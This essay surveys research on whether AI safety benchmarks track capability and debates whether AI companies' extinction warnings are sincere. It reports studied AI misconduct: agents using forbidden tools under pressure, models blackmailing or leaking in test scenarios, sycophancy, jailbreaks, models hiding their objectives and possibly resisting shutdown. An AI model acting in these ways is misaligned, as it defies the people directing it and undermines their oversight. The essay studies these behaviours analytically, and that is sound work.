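*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 publicly downloadable chat models with between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters. They are from the generation of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, both released in the first half of 2024, or slightly older. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so they weren't writing as sceptics about the danger.

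They first ran every model on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They then rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.

Next they used principal component analysis to combine the 12 results into one score. This method gives each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible while the squares of the weights add up to 1. With only two benchmarks that rise and fall together, each weight would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. In the real data, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variance across all 12 benchmarks,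 so a model that was good at one kind of task was usually good at the rest.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability, ranked them again on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, or 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −1. If the two weakest of four models swap places on the safety benchmark, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Ren and colleagues call the result a benchmark's capabilities correlation. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means the more capable models did worse on safety.

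To judge what counts as a high correlation, they looked at how strongly the capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which was 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly hardly measures anything else. They counted anything below 40% as low.

### Which kinds of safety rise with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The table gives some examples from each end of the range.

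| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | | |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| **Low or negative** | | |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
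| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The yardstick of 67.5% makes the overlap look slightly greater than it is, because a combined score correlates more strongly with the benchmarks in it than they do with each other. If the capability score captures 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about 84%, the square root of 0.708. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close even to that. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, reached 62.1% and looks more like a mixture of capability and something else.

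GPQA has been called a safety benchmark because it was intended to help researchers study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. But a model's score on GPQA only measures how many hard science questions it answers correctly.

The biosecurity result is negative almost by definition, because the test is a multiple-choice quiz on which wrong answers count as safer, and more capable models know more about most subjects. The result still matters because it means developers have more dangerous knowledge to filter out or guard with each new generation of models.

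The sycophancy result is more surprising. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggested that models learn to flatter from users' approval, and that may be part of the cause. But Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −65.6%, in 27 base models, which hadn't yet had chat training or been rewarded for agreeing with users. In this generation, the larger and better-trained base models were already more likely to agree with the user.

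The jailbreak figure is much less certain. With 26 models, a correlation of −31.4% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −63% to +9%, and even that assumes the models are independent, although eight of them are versions of Qwen 1.5. Capability gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, but the result is too uncertain to conclude that more capable models were easier to jailbreak.

Benchmarks with similar descriptions can correlate with capability in opposite directions. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what most people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests whether it avoids wrongdoing when trying to win a game. Tests of whether an adversary can make a model fail also differed in this way. An older test, made of sentences that people had written to confuse earlier models, correlated with capability at 81.5%. A newer one, in which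 another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the tested model complies, correlated at −42.8%.

### A score that measures two things

The low figure for calibration depends on how researchers measure it. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. This matters for safety because a doctor or an operator needs to know when to stop relying on the model. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gave and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

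Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and a lower score is better. Model A is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, so its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, so its score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so B scores better only because it is more accurate. Model C is also right 90% of the time but is always 100% confident. It scores 0.10, far better than A, even though it is the only miscalibrated model of the three.

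If a model always states the same confidence *c* and has accuracy *a*, the formula splits neatly into two parts:

Brier score = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Only (*c* − *a*)² measures calibration. The other part shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. The table's calibration error is the square root of the average of (*c* − *a*)². It is 0 for Ada and Ben and 0.10 for Cleo.

On a broad test of knowledge, Ren and colleagues found that chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, whereas calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better Brier score and claim that the model is better calibrated, when it has only become more accurate. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because accuracy then stays about the same. Calibration error rose by 11.5% on average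 after chat training.

### Free progress and how to sell it

Someone who thinks safety is already built into AI development can fairly cite the benchmarks at the top of the table. Larger models repeated fewer misconceptions and knew more about ordinary morality, and their developers didn't need a safety department to achieve this. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They write that if a benchmark measures something worth having and scores rise with capability, future models will probably have more of it, and safety researchers should work on something else.

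More capable models do not always score as safer, as the bottom of the table shows. Greater capability made models more truthful, but it also gave them more knowledge about pathogens and made them more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A model can improve on most safety benchmarks and still be more dangerous overall, because one kind of harm may outweigh the rest.

Ren and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what a general gain in capability brings. The idea is close to the one Christiano put to Wiblin in 2019, but benchmarks make it measurable. Suppose existing models score 5 points higher on a truthfulness test for each extra point of capability. A company releases a model that is 2 points more capable and scores 12 points higher on the test. Ten of those points would be expected from the gain in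 capability, and the other two are differential progress.

If the company advertises all 12 points as the work of its safety team, that is safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains or ordinary product work as progress on safety. The announcement suggests that the company has done something to offset the dangers of a more capable model, when mostly it hasn't. Customers may not care where the points came from, since the model is more truthful either way.

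Ren and colleagues give an example from Google DeepMind, which used a social bias benchmark called BBQ. In half of BBQ's questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. The other half, which the benchmark's creators included for contrast, states the answer plainly and so tests reading comprehension. Scores on that half correlated with capability at 76.8%, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

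Public relations is only one of the three sources of safetywashing they describe. They also think that people label a paper "safety" because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, and that researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. These two explanations implicate the safety field itself, whose role critics of corporate hype rarely mention. The paper doesn't count how often any of the three occurs, so it shows that safetywashing is easy but not how common it is.

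They propose publishing every new safety benchmark with its capabilities correlation. This would help, but people could easily misread the number. Fast cars tend to have good brakes, but brakes still matter for safety, and manufacturers still have to design them. Similarly, a company that can afford to train a very capable model can usually afford more post-training, and this alone could produce a correlation. It can't fully explain the result for TruthfulQA, where the correlation was still 69.7% in base models. But for properties that depend on post-training, a high correlation is compatible with a great deal of deliberate safety work.

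### The attack on alignment theory

Ren and colleagues also criticise alignment theory, which starts from a feared outcome, such as a system that is cleverer than people and pursues the wrong goal, and reasons back to problems that researchers should study now. They set out the verbal arguments for and against several research areas and found plausible ones on both sides. For example, theorists distinguish a system's capability from its "aimability", or how readily people can direct it towards a goal. An opponent can reply that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy them mostly makes it cleverer.

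On the two alignment benchmarks in the study, the opponent seems to be right. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, either directly or through another model's predictions, and the scores mostly reflect capability. From this and similar results, the paper concludes that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". It makes an exception for speculation about what might go wrong, such as a system resisting correction.

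An alignment theorist could reasonably reply that MT-Bench, which consists of 80 questions with follow-ups, gives a model no chance to pursue a goal of its own. The system Christiano feared understands what people want, so it would do very well on such a test, and its high score would correlate with capability as he would expect. The paper acknowledges that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The correlations are therefore good evidence that a high alignment score doesn't make a model safe, but they do little to show that the theorists' worry is unfounded.

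A similar objection applies to many tests of a model's values. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) discusses benchmarks that describe a situation in a few lines and ask a model to judge it or choose what to do. One might describe an AI system that learns it will be replaced tomorrow and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent might instead come across the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to work out for itself that the email concerned it. Its output would be a command that a computer carries out, and the consequences would affect its next decision.

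Treating the questionnaire as a test of safety assumes that a model's answers match its behaviour once software connects it to tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think this unlikely, but they call their evidence preliminary and the question open. They class both MACHIAVELLI and ETHICS as questionnaires, so their objection weakens the discouraging results as well as the encouraging ones. It does not weaken ETHICS as a test of whether a model can predict people's moral judgements, which is a useful ability but different from behaving safely.

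If the theorists say that no current test detects the real danger, they should help build a better one. Several groups have tried to do this by watching agents act.

### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when the safe way of finishing a job doesn't work. It tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its 5,874 scenarios concern computer security, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which covers agents that copy themselves or gather resources.

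In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the way it used the tool didn't cause the error. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, for example by bringing the deadline closer or warning of financial losses. The messages come from senders as senior as the company's board. The agent can decline to continue at any stage. The score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at least once.

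On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%, so a test without pressure would have made it look like one of the safest models. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the tool was allowed, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average. This supports the objection to questionnaires, since many models that gave the right answer still used the tool.

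To compare this conduct with general quality, the researchers used the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They treated the website as a measure of capability, though *Safetywashing* had classed it as an alignment benchmark a year earlier. The correlation between quality and safety was about 0.10, and they conclude that the two are largely decoupled. But with only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

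The individual scores are more informative than the correlation. Under pressure, o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%. All three were among the leading models of mid-2025, so their general ability can hardly explain the gap. OpenAI's newer models did much better than its older GPT-4o, which used the tool in 46.1% of scenarios, while Google's models did not improve steadily. The developers must have done something differently that mattered, though the experiment wasn't enough to identify what.

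Some of the good behaviour also depended on the forbidden tool's name. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its effects, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The scenarios are also artificial, since few agents in real jobs would have one broken tool and one forbidden tool and then receive a dozen threatening messages. The percentages are best used to compare models, and they don't predict how often agents misbehave at work.

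### An audit of agent benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score. The five independent researchers ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by combining GPQA with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPQA was originally a safety benchmark but had become a capability benchmark.

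More capable models did better on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with a correlation of +0.60 between capability and success across 20 models. But they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and good conduct in those scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models. If these results are right, a company that chooses the best model for the job may be choosing one that is more likely to misbehave.

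The negative correlation became much weaker when Wang and colleagues added more models. It was −0.16 across 40 models, with an interval that still included −0.44, and +0.07 across the 19 new models alone. They planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. The difference between the two outcomes is better supported than either correlation. On the 20 models with both measurements, the correlations differed by 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Capability predicted success at work much better than it predicted restraint, but it is unknown whether capability made misconduct more likely.

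The audit also shows how easily a small sample can produce a misleading pattern. In an early comparison of seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at resisting harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A claim that safety rises or falls with capability therefore has a considerable risk of being wrong if it is based on only a handful of models.

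Some of the benchmarks had odd scoring rules. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and scores 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, though all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

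In AgentHarm, a model is given harmful tasks, such as a fraud with several steps, and its safety score falls as it completes more of them. A model that tries to commit the fraud and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of the 18 models, which may be partly because it was incapable of completing the tasks. In R-Judge, it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records, so a developer could call it the safest model or one of the worst, depending on the benchmark.

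Among newer models, the more capable ones may be better at resisting jailbreaks. On a test with three published jailbreak prompts, Wang and colleagues found a correlation between capability and safety of +0.08 in the original group and +0.34 across 41 models, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60. The models of early 2024 had shown a slightly negative correlation on human-written jailbreaks. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the relationship changed, but one would expect such a change if the companies with the most capable models had also spent more on making refusals robust. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety from one developer to another, which again suggests that developers' choices matter.

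### Whether safety benchmarks agree with each other

A correlation between capability and safety means little if the safety benchmarks don't measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and kept 48 of the benchmarks after discarding those that gave unreliable rankings. The main findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

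The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in roughly the same order. Capability benchmarks in the same group usually did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs within a group had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't blame bad design alone, and the disagreement may partly reflect the subject. A model can be fair to women and unfair to immigrants, so two good tests of bias might well disagree. Even so, a claim that "safety" rose or fell with capability needs to specify the benchmark.

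Part of the agreement between benchmarks came from their format. Benchmarks that used another language model to grade free-text answers tended to rank models alike, even when they supposedly measured different things. When the researchers sorted benchmarks by whether they used this kind of grading, a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. A new safety score may therefore partly reflect which answers an automated grader tends to rate highly, a problem that also arose in the Canadian study of Llama Guard.

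The larger study confirms the mixed results from 2024. Scores on some ethics and bias benchmarks correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. Scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher refusal score might reflect better judgement or just more caution. Customers can't tell which if a company publishes only one of the two refusal rates.

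Desai and colleagues also returned to BBQ. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may be bad at noticing when a question can't be answered. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a better score may only mean that the model reasons better. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

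## Whether the warnings are sincere and whom they serve

Companies choose which safety results to publish, and critics suspect that they also choose their warnings for effect. Executives' beliefs from before they had anything to sell help show whether they are sincere, but lobbying records, share prices and experiments on audiences are better evidence of whether the warnings benefit their companies.

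### Alexander's arguments

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the companies against both charges. He lists the motives that cynics attribute to them (hyping the product, distracting people from present harms and capturing regulators) and calls all of these stories "clearly false".

1. AI experts with no ties to large companies are just as worried as those who have them.
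2. The company leaders who give the warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry.
3. If the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

Even if all this is right, it refutes less than he claims. A plot requires intent, but a company can profit from a warning without planning to. So Serazio's charge that a warning can double as a sales pitch would still stand even if every executive were proved honest.

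### Experts with nothing to sell

Alexander's evidence about independent experts comes mainly from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the 2024 survey. The respondents had all published at leading AI venues, and Alexander describes them as mostly academics without a company affiliation. He reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

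Answering a survey doesn't raise anyone's share price, so the result is hard to explain as marketing. But the percentages are imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the previous survey of 2,778 researchers, which worded the question differently for different people. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents were evidently giving a rough impression.

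Worried researchers may also have been more willing to reply. Only about 15% of those invited in 2023 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but the opinions of people who never answered are unknown. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, half of the replies would come from worried people even if only a third of the field was worried. A third would still be far too many to attribute to company propaganda.

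The survey supports the claim that concern is common outside the companies, but not that outsiders are "just as" worried. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers only the next decade, and Marks says that concern rises with seniority, so leading safety staff may be much more worried than the typical researcher. That wouldn't necessarily mean they are exaggerating, because people who fear AI are more likely to take a job preventing disaster.

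Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Bengio took up the same cause that year. Alexander notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is a fair point, because a financial interest is as much a reason to doubt reassurance as to doubt alarm. Someone who discounted everyone with such an interest would have to rely on people like Bengio and the academics in the survey, who are experts on how to build AI but not on how a society might survive it.

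### What Amodei said in 2013

Alexander cites a document dated 27 October 2013 to support the claim that the warnings are older than the companies. It records a long discussion between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's small organisation for studying the dangers of superintelligent AI. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. The institute published an edited transcript on its website in January 2014, nearly two years before OpenAI existed and seven before Anthropic did.

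The date rules out the simplest kind of insincerity, in which Amodei made up the concern once he had a product. The document is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that Amodei gave "the exact same warnings" then. He joined a debate about how a charity should study the danger, which shows that he took it seriously but isn't a public forecast that it was near.

The later record is closer to what he says now. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said that he worked mainly on safety and hoped organisations developing AI could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, in an account Alexander quotes, that he proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Private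 arguments like these are better evidence of belief than speeches because no customers were present to impress.

Altman has a similar history. He wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he emailed Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI in December.

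That email suggests the best answer to Alexander. People who think AI will be enormously powerful are the most likely to found AI companies, and many of them will also think it could be enormously dangerous. We should therefore expect founders to have a history of warnings whether or not the warnings now help them sell. Even a founder who was once sincere may stop believing his warnings but keep repeating them because they help him sell. More plausibly, he still believes them but never examines that belief very hard, because it has made him rich.

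### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HRD's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post on X, where he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt". He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with him within a day. Until then, researchers who quit in protest had mostly criticised OpenAI rather than Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

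The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not a sham. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would otherwise move faster. His testimony counts against the view that safety talk is insincere rhetoric, but it supports the charge that sincere words change too little.

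Four days after the resignation, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), two things had convinced him that development must slow down. One was that progress had accelerated since the middle of the year, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

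His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its offices and systems. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would require a waiver from American antitrust law. Finally, the democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Infobae observes that Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. The steps that would slow development required agreement from other companies or governments.

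Rivals quickly voiced support for him. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither statement endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but that President Trump refused a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly.

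Critics objected to the timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing for its first sale of shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO) while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf argues that an industry shouldn't police itself because moral concern and self-interest can't be relied on to coincide. This argument doesn't depend on showing that Amodei is lying.

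The stronger half of the objection is that Anthropic was in the lead. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so a general slowdown would suit Anthropic better than its rivals. The share sale is weaker evidence, because a frightening essay just before an offering could lower the share price as easily as raise it. The company would also have treated investors much worse by telling them of the danger only after they had paid.

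### Cheap talk and costly acts

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing and listeners can't check it. A costly signal is an act that reveals belief or intent because an insincere party would find it too expensive. Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should learn from either. The odds that an executive believes in the danger change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | believes) / P(evidence | does not believe)

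The following numbers are invented. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that an executive believes AI is dangerous. Believers would issue a public warning with probability 0.9, and non-believers would do so with probability 0.6, because warnings attract investors. A warning therefore moves the odds to 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which raises the probability of belief only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the executive also gives up something valuable. Among executives who have issued a warning, believers would do this with probability 0.4 and non-believers with probability 0.1. The odds rise fourfold to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

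An executive's failure to make a sacrifice is also evidence. The odds become 1.5 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 1 to 1, which returns the observer to 50%. Karpf's remark about the IPO has roughly this much force. The missing sacrifice cancels the evidence from the warning, but it is far from proof of a lie, since on these numbers most believers make no sacrifice either.

The calculation fails if the delay is less of a sacrifice than it looks. Suppose the executive privately knows that the finished product has a fault and would have to be delayed anyway. Non-believers would then announce a delay "for safety" as readily as believers, with probability 0.4, and the odds should stay at 1.5 to 1. An observer who doesn't know about the fault will still calculate 86%. However large a sacrifice appears, it is evidence of belief only to the extent that non-believers would be less willing to make it.

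Altman gave an example on the day of Amodei's essay, when he told *Fortune* that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares in 2026 because of everything happening with safety. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called this "a cheeky dig at his arch-rival", because OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. OpenAI therefore gave up little or nothing by postponing the listing.

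Anthropic's acts are harder to judge. On 30 November, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and its shares jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If executives expected that reaction, they would have paused even if they didn't care about safety. But investors may have liked the decision for reasons nobody foresaw, so the executives' sincerity should be judged by what they expected the pause to cost when they decided.

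The same caution applies to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This was a real loss, which the company was still contesting in court eight months later. But the dispute also won the company admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. A refusal to help with surveillance also reveals little about whether executives fear extinction.

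Individuals have given clearer signals of sincerity. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could gain from talk of powerful AI or lose from the regulation such talk invites. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later stopped enforcing such promises, but he couldn't have counted on that.

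These sacrifices are good evidence of what Coxon and Kokotajlo believe, but their account of what their bosses believe is only testimony. The employees' letter of July 2026 in favour of pacing development adds testimony from more people. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The anonymous signatories gained no publicity, and some presumably feared a reaction at work, which would be odd if their employers had organised the letter to sell shares.

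### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company also acknowledges that people inside it have raised the concern. Anthropic says future models might resist shutdown in ways that resemble blackmail, though it doesn't claim that Claude does this now.

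Some of the less dramatic passages are more informative. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. Nolan reports that Anthropic therefore admits its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

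Newspapers emphasized the section's length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Facebook, now Meta, and 50,400 for Quantinuum. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which are not generally expected to cause a catastrophe, so long lists of risks seem to be partly a habit of lawyers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

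The warning is weak evidence of sincere belief. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told the Hindustan Times that once regulators have signed off on a company's disclosures, its liability for fraud is limited if disaster strikes.

The tone is better evidence, because a prospectus is addressed to the investors whom the warnings supposedly impress. If fear sells shares, the document should dwell on how destructive the technology could be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in impersonal language. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Amodei himself puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. With its own money at stake, Anthropic apparently thought investors would prefer to hear less about this. That counts against the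 idea that it frightens people to raise its valuation, though it also means that investors got a milder account than the public did.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with the claim that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the company will slow down only when everyone does, but then its fear does not affect its plans until others agree to slow down.

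Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the directors. Other shareholders therefore won't easily be able to force the company to be more or less cautious about safety, and its chief executive will find it harder than most to blame investors for his decisions.

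### Whether it would be a good plot

Alexander's last argument, that the supposed plots would be stupid, resembles LeCun's complaint about the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The argument has some merit, because a firm that keeps calling its product dangerous gives officials a reason to restrict it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. The department cited unspecified national-security concerns, so the warnings may not have been the cause, but they probably did not help.

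Anthropic went public in November with a record offering, from which its founders received nearly $2 billion, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The shares later fell below their initial price of $83. Two months of front-page talk about extinction clearly didn't ruin the offering, but it's impossible to tell whether it helped, because the company's revenue was also growing very fast.

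The argument from stupidity also holds only if somebody has to design the strategy. Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal*, HRD's source, that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, and its reputation for safety had drawn him there. A company that finds its warnings attract good researchers can benefit without any plot, and it has no reason to stop giving them. This is the most defensible form of the self-interest charge, and Alexander's arguments don't address it.

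### Who lobbied for what

The companies' lobbying shows how far they seek rules that hurt smaller rivals, as the capture charge predicts.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted almost every start-up. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill, for instance by removing the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI.

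OpenAI's opposition is consistent with the charge of regulatory capture, since Altman had asked the Senate for licensing a year earlier and his company then fought a law aimed mainly at firms like itself. An ordinary dislike of liability would explain the opposition equally well. Anthropic's qualified support is only weak evidence against the charge, because the company first reduced the burden the law would place on it.

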